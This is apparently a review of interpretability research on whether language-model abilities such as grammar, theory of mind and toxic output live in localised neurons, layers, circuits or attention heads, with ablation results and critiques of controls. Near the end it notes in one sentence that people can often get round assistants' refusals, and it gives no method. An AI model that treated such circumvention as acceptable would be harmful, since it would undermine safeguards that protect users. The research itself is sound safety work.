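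The random units should come from the same layers as the region, because disabling units does more damage in some layers than in others. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compared neurons selected for grammar with the same number of random neurons in each layer. Disabling the 5,228 selected neurons, 1.1 percent of the total, changed the part of speech of the next word in 41.2 percent of cases on average. The paper describes its results as strong evidence that some neurons are specialised for grammar.

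Some studies use the units that respond least to the concept as their control. This comparison can mislead because a contrast measures only differences in activity. A neuron that is equally active on toxic and polite comments scores near zero, even if the model cannot write a sentence without it.

A few units have activations many times larger than the rest, and neither kind of control accounts for them. A random one percent of units will include hardly any of them. If the region includes many, the comparison confuses the effect of removing the concept with the effect of removing very large activations. Control units with the same typical activation magnitude as the region's units would separate the two effects.

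Control tasks are just as important. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of critical neurons reduced scores to zero on every task tested. A researcher using only a toxicity classifier might have mistaken those neurons for a toxicity region, because gibberish gets a low toxicity score. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) identified a "core language region" of parameters that were important in three languages. Setting the top 1 percent of them to zero raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude. This confirms that the model needs these parameters, but perplexity can't show whether it needs them specifically for language or for everything it does.

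### Double dissociation

The usual way to show that a region is specific to one behaviour comes from neuropsychology. Researchers damage two regions, test two tasks each time, and look for opposite patterns of loss. The numbers below are invented:

| Region removed | Accuracy at recognising toxic comments | Accuracy at arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Toxicity region | 62% | 78% |
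| Arithmetic region | 88% | 45% |
| Random region | 89% | 79% |

Without the third row, the toxicity result would have an alternative explanation: recognising toxic comments may simply be the more fragile task, which any serious damage would affect first. The arithmetic region makes this unlikely, because its removal does far more harm to arithmetic. If $\Delta_{R,T}$ is the accuracy lost on task $T$ after the removal of region $R$, a double dissociation requires

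$$\Delta_{\text{tox},\,\text{tox}} > \Delta_{\text{arith},\,\text{tox}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{arith},\,\text{arith}} > \Delta_{\text{tox},\,\text{arith}}$$

Here the losses are 28 against 2 points for toxicity, and 35 against 2 for arithmetic.

Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that the model has two separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1993 in which graded damage to small neural networks produced double dissociations, although the networks had no separate modules. The safer conclusion is that the two tasks depend on the two regions to different degrees.

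The outcome can also depend on how researchers choose the regions. Wu and colleagues located neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models, removed them, and measured how much worse each model predicted text in both languages. They found language-specific structure, but the damage was uneven between the languages. This asymmetry reversed when they ranked neurons by the difference in activation instead of by activation times gradient, so researchers who used only one ranking would have reported its direction as a fact about the models.

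### The language network and the outlier objection

The best-known evidence for a functional region in language models comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. In ten models, removing selected units that made up 0.125 percent of the total caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations. Removing random units had an effect size of 0.1. The selected units also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations, C++ code or random characters, none of which had been used to select them.

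The study does not show a dissociation between language and other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand a written question, so it fails at every task. Without those units, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". This could be a selective loss of language, but a general breakdown would look much the same.

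Hanna and colleagues suspect that setting the selected neurons to zero damages the model as a whole. Some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and models are so sensitive to them that storing their values less precisely can be disastrous. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that looks for differences in activation tends to select these outliers. The random control would not reveal the problem, because it would include few of them.

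The way AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units weakens part of this argument. They used Welch's $t$, which stays the same if all of a unit's activations are 20 times larger, so large activations alone don't raise a unit's rank. But an outlier that reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words would still rank highly, and many outliers may distinguish them because the two kinds of text differ so much.

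Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the language-network study, come closest to answering this objection. They used the same kind of localiser for grammar and tested whether it favours outliers regardless of the contrast. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the search on two halves of the data. If outliers dominated the ranking, the same units should have come up both times. The overlap was 1.03 percent, about what two random selections of 1 percent would share. Jamaa and colleagues' results also count against a general form of the objection. Removing the units they selected did no more damage than removing random ones, which would be surprising if the method always selected outliers that the model can't function without.

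The evidence from ablation is less reassuring. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the average loss of accuracy on grammatical judgments under several conditions:

| Units removed | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17% | 12.72% |
| 1%, set to a mean | 7.88% | 5.82% |

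The selected units clearly matter more than random ones when the region is small, but the difference almost disappears at 5 percent. The loss also varied between models, from 0.76 percent in DeepSeek to 20.91 percent in Gemma.

The last row was meant to show that the findings do not depend on zeroing, but the mean used was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models this mean was almost exactly zero, so using it was nearly the same as zeroing. Either intervention would push an outlier with a typical activation of 50 far outside its normal range. A better test would set each unit to its own mean and compare the region with random units of similar magnitude. Until someone does this for the language network, the outlier explanation remains possible for the contrast between sentences and non-words, though the shuffled labels make it less likely for grammar.

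### Theory of mind: a positive result and a negative one

AlKhamissi and colleagues used only twenty stories in their theory-of-mind search. *On Emergent Social World Models* used 1,400 short texts, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intentions. Its main ablation experiments involved 20 models and eight versions of the localiser. For each version, the researchers removed at most 1 percent of the units and compared the result with that of removing the same number of units that showed almost no contrast.

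Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by an estimated 0.25 on the statistical model's scale (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.35). It also lowered performance on pragmatics, the understanding of indirect meaning such as irony and hints, by 0.30. According to the paper, this is suggestive evidence that the two abilities share units.

The selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by only 0.06 more than the control units did (0.02 to 0.11), and pragmatics by 0.07 more. If these figures are on the same scale as the total effects, around three quarters of the damage would have occurred with units unrelated to the contrast. Only three of the eight localisers beat their controls, one of them marginally.

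It is also unclear how specific the effect is. The researchers found no credible loss on two general language benchmarks, but the estimate was 0.13 with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, wide enough to include a loss as large as the one on theory of mind. They could not show that the effect was larger on pragmatics than on general language. Performance fell about as much on entity tracking, where the model has to remember which object is in which box, as it did on theory of mind. The region may therefore help the model keep track of who and what is where, which false-belief stories also require.

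Jamaa and colleagues found no such advantage over controls. They tested models with up to 90 billion parameters, using three theory-of-mind benchmarks with different kinds of stories and three tests of mathematics, two of which involve images. They drew 15 random control regions for each model, so an unlucky choice of random units probably doesn't explain the result.

Removing the least active units surprisingly hurt performance on the MATH benchmark, perhaps because the units were ranked by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Units that the model needs for all arithmetic respond to both, so they would not stand out in the contrast, and some could end up in the control region.

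The results also fail the test for a double dissociation, because on all three theory-of-mind (ToM) benchmarks

$$\Delta_{\text{arith},\,\text{ToM}} > \Delta_{\text{ToM},\,\text{ToM}}$$

which is the wrong way round. The arithmetic units may support demanding reasoning in general, or they may include units that are important for almost everything. In either case, the theory-of-mind contrast did not find the units that matter most for theory of mind.

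The two studies are compatible if the effect is small and depends on the stories. *On Emergent Social World Models* used 1,400 texts, 20 models and a statistical model that pools them, so it could detect a difference that Jamaa and colleagues would have missed. A small average advantage over a control region supports a causal role for some of the units, but it is far from enough to show that a model has a distinct region for theory of mind.

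### Circuits as an alternative

Hanna and colleagues propose looking for circuits instead of sets of units. They define a circuit as the smallest set of components and connections that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, so sufficiency is part of the definition. For ten tasks in five models, they estimated the effect of each connection, then added the most important ones until the circuit recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement, and five tested uses of language, such as recalling a country's capital.

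The circuits were small, from 0.71 percent of all connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00 percent for remembering the colours of objects. The median overlap (the Jaccard index) between two circuits for formal tasks was 0.15, only slightly higher than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. If there were a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the five formal tasks should overlap with each other and not with the rest.

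Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Kisako and colleagues found the same kind of separation between language and arithmetic in five other models. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, although the inputs share no words. When the models had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it, the circuits differed, even with the same input. This suggests that the circuits depend on the task and not just the vocabulary, which comparing toxic and clean comments could not easily show.

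Kisako and colleagues caution that two circuits can share few connections and still depend on each other, because those few may account for most of the circuits' effect. How much two circuits appear to share also depends on their size. When they kept the top 2.5 percent of connections in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also do arithmetic reasonably well. In Qwen3 8B, such transfer between tasks shrank when they kept only as many connections as each task needed, so some of the apparent sharing probably came from unneeded connections.

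Circuit analysis, like gradient scoring, is hard to apply to toxicity because it requires a definite correct answer and also a corrupted input that changes that answer.

### Lesions without a chosen region

Roll and colleagues systematically damaged parts of language models and recorded what went wrong, rather than selecting units for a function and then removing them. They used five models of about a billion parameters each. In every layer, they set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices (four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward block). Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms from a test based on human aphasia.

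Lesions to feed-forward and attention blocks caused symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 59.4 percent of outputs after feed-forward lesions and 56.8 percent after attention lesions, but the symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words. This contrast recurred in all three model families and with a different scoring model, but it was small. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points averaged over all lesions, and 8.05 when the lesion removed a whole matrix.

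The effects of damage also depended on its depth in the model. Grammatical and many semantic symptoms were most common after damage to early layers, while fluency problems peaked after damage around 60 percent of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. Damaging a control region with many units in the last layers could therefore seem harmless just because of the region's depth.

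The models broke down differently from people. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4 percent of the models' outputs and 10.9 percent of the texts from people in the comparison, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4 percent of the models' outputs and 45.2 percent of the people's texts. Roll and colleagues regard their lesions as a stress test, not as evidence of what a component normally does, partly because zeroing weights can create states that never occurred in training. Replacing weights with their average gave similar results, but this check is limited if the weights average close to zero, as they commonly do.

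*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal makes a model's text resemble a chosen type of aphasia. A classifier first learned to tell several types of aphasia apart from scrambled text. The search then removed heads until the classifier recognised the desired type, and restored any that turned out not to be needed. It succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, compared with 2 to 10 for methods that used statistics of patients' speech to choose which heads to remove. Because the search tried different sets of heads until one gave the right output, its success shows that such a set exists, but not that those heads normally perform the function that the aphasia impairs. Sets for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, and their effects often failed to carry over from telling a story to explaining how to make a sandwich.

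In larger models, small lesions may have no visible effect. When Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. When they damaged several layers at once, the contrast between attention and feed-forward blocks reappeared. If removing a suspected toxicity region changes nothing, the region may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may be able to do the same work.

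## Toxic language: what neuron and layer studies found

### Damping expert neurons

Suau and colleagues developed their expert scores for AurA (2024), a method that weakens toxicity neurons instead of removing them. Some of the same researchers had earlier used expert neurons to make a model write about a chosen concept, by fixing each neuron at its typical level for texts about that concept. Setting such neurons to zero had failed to suppress a concept. In the 7-billion-parameter model MPT-7B, zeroing a small set of toxicity neurons lowered toxicity a little, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. Halving the activations worked better and could be applied to about 4,000 neurons. The best combination of set size and damping reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92.

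AurA avoids having to choose either number. It leaves neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or less alone and multiplies the response of every other neuron by

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

The neuron in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.8125 and gets a factor of 0.375, so a response of 2 becomes 0.75. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 keeps 96 percent of its response. The factors don't depend on the input, so an engineer can multiply them into the weights once, and the model runs as fast as before.

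Suau and colleagues tested seven models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with an open classifier in place of Perspective API:

| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: original | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
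| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA more than halved toxicity in Mistral-7B, but plain zeroing reduced toxicity further in both Mistral and Llama 2, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing achieved little in the other five models. Llama 2 and Mistral are the only two of the seven with gated feed-forward blocks, which may partly explain the difference. Zeroing also lowered Llama 2's score on common-sense questions from 0.531 to 0.489, while AurA lowered it only to 0.529. AurA's main advantage is that it works reasonably well in every model without tuning.

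The effect was proportionally much larger after harmless prompts than after toxic ones. In Mistral-7B, the toxicity score fell from 0.283 to 0.088 for harmless prompts and from 0.738 to 0.486 for toxic ones.

As a control, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of neurons matters. They conclude that the selected neurons generate toxicity. The control supports a causal role for the set as a whole, but the set includes every neuron above chance, so we learn little about where in the model toxicity comes from.

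### The dispute over preference training

Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium almost unchanged (their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99) but made the corresponding neurons less active. They describe the model's capacity for toxic text as bypassed rather than removed.

They also followed one swear word through the model, using 295 prompts that originally produced it. They read off the model's provisional prediction after each attention and feed-forward step, and found that the steps that raised the word's probability most were all feed-forward blocks. After DPO, those blocks raised it much less.

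The toxic neurons do become less active after DPO, but that may not be why toxicity fell. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They then set only those neurons in the pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO. If the neurons' lower activity were the main cause, the patched model should have been almost as harmless as the trained one.

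| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for between 2.5 and 24 percent of the reduction, with the largest share in the small model where Lee and colleagues had found them. The patch held each neuron at a constant level, which also removed any bursts of activity on particular words, so if anything it should have overstated the neurons' role.

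To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds to the residual stream along the probe's direction $w$, and how far DPO lowered that amount:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A neuron can add toxicity even if its value vector points away from the toxic direction $w$, because activations can be negative. If the value vector has a component of −2 along $w$ and the activation is −0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 along $w$. If DPO raises the activation to −0.1, the neuron adds only 0.2, so DPO has reduced toxicity through a neuron whose list of promoted words would not look toxic.

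Neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. It reproduced about 86 percent of DPO's effect in Llama and about 94 percent in Gemma.

These groups contain 52 to 58 percent of all feed-forward neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected those neurons after training because they had moved in the right direction. The groups are therefore not a region in any useful sense. The remaining neurons moved the other way and partly cancelled the effect, which probably explains how the patch could outdo DPO. Patching also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences less like the originals. In GPT-2 medium, a measure of word overlap fell from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas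 DPO left it at 0.195. The study is better evidence against a small toxicity region than for a four-part mechanism.

*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) supports the negative result. Amplifying toxic value vectors made toxicity rise quickly, but suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them sometimes made it rise again. Both findings make sense if these vectors can produce toxic text but the model has many other ways to produce it. The paper proposes replacing the list of vectors with a toxic subspace, a set of directions that extends across the whole model.

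Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues' first point, that DPO leaves the toxic weights in place. In all four models, they found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the value vectors before and after training.

### Editing whole layers in GPT-2 XL

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, used causal tracing to find which layers of GPT-2 XL contribute to toxic output. They chose about 1,298 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that looked harmless but usually led the model to write something toxic. Causal tracing of a fact adds noise to the fact's subject. Toxic text has no equivalent subject, so they added noise to the phrase in each prompt that Perspective API rated most toxic. They then measured how far restoring the original activations brought back the probability of the first toxic token. For most prompts, the first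 six of the model's 48 feed-forward blocks had the largest effect.

If toxicity were stored in these layers, they should also be the best ones to change. Das and colleagues edited them with MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts, which treats a feed-forward block as a memory and calculates a change to its weights that attaches a new continuation to a phrase. Here the new continuation was a standard refusal:

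| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| Several random layers | 28.61% | 106.06 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.37% | 133 |
| Several traced layers | 53.42% | 105.63 |

The paper's main result, a fall in toxicity from 62.86 to 28.61 percent, came from editing random layers. Editing the traced layers had much less effect and raised perplexity by almost as much. When the new continuation was the first word of a harmless reply, editing random layers again reduced toxicity more, to 45.78 percent compared with 57.4 percent for the traced layers, but perplexity was higher, at 129 compared with 98.88. Das and colleagues point out that earlier work on facts also found that tracing does not reliably identify the best layers to edit.

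The random edits succeeded partly by damaging the model. In one example, the edited model kept repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the refusal it was supposed to learn. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of the continuations at 2.73 after random edits, 3.19 after edits to random early layers and 3.29 after edits to traced layers.

Tracing did better when Das and colleagues deleted instead of edited. Deletion lowers the probability of the toxic token without prescribing a replacement, and a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original. They compared the methods on about 100 prompts:

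| Change | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit random early layers | 27.25% | 133 | 3.19 |
| Edit traced layers | 31.27% | 105.63 | 3.29 |
| Delete in random early layers | 19.41% | 125.94 | 3.69 |
| Delete in traced layers | 22.25% | 102.38 | 3.82 |

Deletion in traced layers did the least damage and left only slightly more toxicity than deletion in random early layers. This is some evidence that tracing finds useful layers, but it is limited to one older model and to the prompts for which the changes were made. The table also does not include deletion in layers chosen from the whole model, although choosing layers that way had reduced toxicity most when editing.

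The tracing result may reflect how the model processes the prompt more than how it produces toxic text. The noise obscured a phrase in the prompt, and information about a phrase has to pass through the early layers whatever the model does with it later. Restoring those layers would help even if much later layers determined whether the output was toxic.

### EigenShift and the output matrix

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Redefining Experts*. They argue that AurA confuses components that detect toxicity with those that generate it, because it selects neurons by their response to toxic comments and then damps them to change what the model writes.

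They also argue that single neurons are poor detectors. On Jigsaw comments, neurons in four models had an average AUROC of 0.547, compared with 0.633 for layers. These scores are hard to compare because they were calculated differently. A neuron's value for a comment is its highest activation, as in AurA. For a layer, the k-means algorithm sorts the comments' activation vectors into two clusters, and a comment's cluster serves as the prediction. The paper also does not state how it combined the scores of many neurons or layers into one figure.

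The paper's figure for neurons, 0.544, cannot be a plain average over all of them. In BERT, only 11.13 percent of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, and 3.68 percent had one above 0.55. Even if every neuron had the highest score these percentages allow, the average would be about 0.52. The reported figure probably covers only neurons above 0.5. Either way, the paper compares a typical neuron with a layer of hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the layer's advantage is hardly surprising. A better comparison would use the best neurons and test them on new comments.

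Shaik and colleagues also consider neurons just above 0.5 indistinguishable from chance. With 6,090 toxic comments and as many clean ones, an irrelevant neuron's AUROC would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so a score of 0.52 is almost four standard deviations above chance. Between 7 and 16 percent of neurons scored above 0.52. By chance, half of all neurons would score above 0.5, but only 11 to 23 percent did, so something systematic must have lowered the scores. Shorter toxic comments would have this effect, because maximum activations tend to be higher for longer texts.

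Their own method, EigenShift, leaves the neurons alone and changes the output matrix $W$, which turns the last hidden vector $h$ into a score for every word. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Each column $v_i$ of $V$ is a direction in the hidden space, the matching entry $\sigma_i$ of $\Sigma$ determines how strongly that direction affects the scores, and $U$ distributes the effect over the vocabulary. Shaik and colleagues have the model generate text, mark the toxic tokens with a classifier, and collect the hidden vectors from just before each token. The score of a direction is

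$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-toxic}}[v_i \cdot h]$$

They then multiply $\sigma_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ for the highest-scoring directions. This contrast uses text the model writes, so it avoids the mismatch they criticise in AurA.

In Llama 2, EigenShift lowered the toxicity rate from 11.13 to 4.71 percent, while perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84. The results for Mistral-7B were nearly the same. Perplexity rose much less in Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, by at most 4 percent, while toxicity fell by at least two thirds. The method had very little effect on GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on three sets of exam questions, including algebra and US foreign policy, changed by at most three points in any model tested.

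The Llama 2 result came from setting 1,024 of the matrix's 4,096 directions to zero, so the region was a quarter of the matrix's input space. Changing only the top five directions gave a toxicity rate of 9.2 to 9.4 percent for every value of $\alpha$ from −2 to 0.9. Multiplying five directions by 0.9 should make almost no difference, so most of the drop from 11.13 percent to about 9.3 percent probably has another cause, perhaps variation between runs. Compared with 9.3 percent, setting all 1,024 directions to zero halves the toxicity rate.

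The comparison with AurA is also uncertain. In Shaik and colleagues' version, AurA raised Llama 2's perplexity to 19.3, whereas Suau and colleagues had measured 7.96. Zeroing neurons raised it above 43,000, compared with 7.92 in Suau and colleagues' study, probably because Shaik and colleagues zeroed far more neurons. To rank the methods, Shaik and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the fractional reduction in toxicity, $T$, and $1/(1+|P|)$, where $P$ is the fractional change in perplexity. EigenShift scores 58 percent on this measure in Mistral-7B. Suau and colleagues' figures for zeroing in the same model would give 81 percent, though they used different prompts.

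### Removing a subspace at the final layer

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, retested EigenShift on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. EigenShift lowered toxicity in Mistral-7B from 50.4 to 34.6 percent and raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.6. In GPT-J-6B, toxicity fell by only 6 points, and perplexity almost doubled.

Their own method also works at the end of the model. They collected continuations of 2,000 toxic prompts, scored each continuation as a whole, and removed its tokens one at a time. A token counted as toxic if the score fell enough without it. For every toxic token $y$ they calculated the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last hidden vector. Singular value decomposition of these gradients then gave a few main directions, the columns of $V_k$, and the intervention removes part of the hidden vector along them:

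$$h' = h - \beta\, V_k V_k^\top h$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, toxicity in Mistral-7B fell to 31.4 percent and perplexity rose to 9.2. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks did not fall. Applying the intervention only when a classifier predicted toxicity gave both lower toxicity (28.6 percent) and lower perplexity (8.6).

Singh and colleagues also tried each layer separately. Removing the directions in early and middle layers had little effect on toxicity, and the final layer had the largest. They interpret this as a sign that late layers directly govern the choice of words. That is true, but the method also favours the final layer by design. If the last hidden vector feeds straight into the output matrix, and $e_u$ is the output vector of word $u$, the gradient is

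$$\nabla_h \log p(y) = e_y - \sum_u p(u)\, e_u$$

Each direction is the toxic word's output vector minus an average of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Removing these directions just before the output is nearly the same as lowering the scores of a list of offensive words. The procedure does not test for a cause earlier in the model.

In GPT-2 medium, the method barely reduced toxicity (from 54.3 to 53.9 percent). Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. But in their table, DETOX, an earlier method that removes toxic directions layer by layer, lowered the same model's toxicity to 24.5 percent. Lee and colleagues had also nearly halved toxicity in GPT-2 medium by subtracting one direction at the last layer.

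### Attention heads

The studies so far changed feed-forward neurons, layers or the output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, looked for toxicity in attention heads. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. If $Z$ is 1 when a head carries its toxic signal and $Y$ is 1 when the text is toxic, this is

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y_{Z=0} = 0 \ \text{ and } \ Y_{Z=1} = 1\big)$$

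Suppose that in 30 of 100 cases the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it, while in the other 70 the signal makes no difference. The probability is then 0.3.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They use a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's output and 32 numbers meant to capture what all heads have in common, such as the topic. The ranking involves no intervention on the model. It depends on whether those 32 numbers capture the confounders, so the paper does not claim full causal identification.

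The study used matched pairs of sentences, which another model, Vicuna-13B, produced by rewriting each original sentence once politely and once offensively. During generation, the study shifted the output of selected attention heads by a multiple of the average difference between the polite and offensive versions. Of the 1,024 heads in each model, it selected 36 in Llama 3 8B, 18 in Vicuna-7B and only 5 in Mistral-7B.

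On prompts derived from ToxiGen, the shift lowered the average toxicity of Llama 3 8B from 0.250 to 0.183, with no change in perplexity. A version that adapts the shift to each prompt lowered it to 0.173, a reduction of 30.9 percent. The choice of heads matters a good deal for steering, since the same shift reduced toxicity by 2.1 percent when applied to 36 random heads and by about 18 percent when applied to heads chosen by a probe.

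Zeroing the heads had a weaker effect than shifting them. Zeroing the top 36 lowered toxicity by 16.4 percent and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. The paper describes these heads as both necessary and sufficient, but this result shows they are not necessary for most of the model's toxic output. Zeroing heads chosen by a probe lowered toxicity by only 4 percent and raised perplexity to 30.5, but the test did not include randomly chosen heads as a control. Shifting a head also adds a polite signal as well as removing a toxic one.

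The side effects are moderate at the recommended settings. Accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, fell from 51.4 to 46.7 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 64.3 to 59.7 percent in Mistral-7B. With 72 heads and twice the strength, Llama's toxicity on another dataset dropped to 0.011, but its fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2, so the low toxicity is mostly a result of broken text.

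Two further checks are weaker than they look. Two of the researchers rated 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three outputs. On Vicuna-13B, toxicity barely changed, going from 0.213 to between 0.204 and 0.215, yet Wang and colleagues present these results as confirmation that the method carries over to larger models.

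### Where the studies place toxicity

Studies disagree about which layers hold the clearest information about toxicity. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models and found that information about the toxicity of both the input and the upcoming output was strongest in the lower layers. Shaik and colleagues found that the best layers for detection were about 60 to 80 percent of the way through models that generate text. The methods explain some of the difference. A trained probe can pick up swear words as soon as they enter the model, whereas grouping the vectors into two clusters separates toxic from clean comments only if toxicity is one of the largest differences between the vectors.

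*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) introduces two more methods, Meow2X and TRNE, which choose layers and neurons by comparing activations on toxic and neutral prompts. They then scale these down or make a small change to the weights. The paper covers five models and 90 configurations. Because the methods compare prompts, the search again starts with components that respond to toxic input.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested whether models use the same features to recognize toxic text and to choose the next word. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 2 2B with transcoders, networks that imitate a block's output using sparse features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that only the probe depended on cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3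 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that only the next token depended on changed the token every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged at 101.8. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.2 1B.

This double dissociation is clear, but it concerns the next token in general, not toxic writing. The next word may be harmless both before and after the change, as in prompts where a moderation report quotes an insult and the model continues with "removed". The two sets of features also overlapped. Removing the shared ones lowered the probe's score to 36.5 and changed the token in 38 percent of cases, so a search that starts from recognition can still find features that affect the output. That may be why AurA works. Damping such features also carries a risk, because Waldis and colleagues found that models write less toxic text when they encode the toxicity of the input strongly.

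Five of the studies altered a version of Mistral-7B, each in a different place:

| Study | What they changed | Fall in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues | All neurons above chance, damped | 54% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | 256 toxic neurons | 10% | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Four groups, over half of all neurons | 73% | 2% |
| Shaik and colleagues | Directions of the output matrix | 53% | 58% |
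| Singh and colleagues | A subspace of the last hidden vector | 38% | 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 attention heads | 24% | 16% |

The studies used different prompts and classifiers, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The results still show that changing very different parts of the same model gives some control over toxicity, so none of these parts is its only location. Changing small regions also tends to have small effects. The largest reductions come from changing a large share of the neurons or from intervening close to the output, where the results of the model's earlier computations are combined.

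Some of these interventions work better together. When Singh and colleagues combined their subspace with EigenShift in Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 34.6 to 28.3 percent, and perplexity hardly changed. Combining it with DETOX lowered toxicity from 34.8 to 29.7 percent. Each method evidently removed some of the toxic signal that the other left.

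## Harmful answers: locating the individual weights

A toxic comment is offensive in its wording, but an answer that explains how to write malware can be polite and still be harmful, because someone could use it. Models trained as assistants normally refuse such requests, but people can often get round the refusal, so the ability to write harmful answers evidently survives the training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, searched for the weights behind this ability. Their study is the strongest recent evidence that a harmful behaviour depends on a very small part of a model.

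### Scoring a single weight

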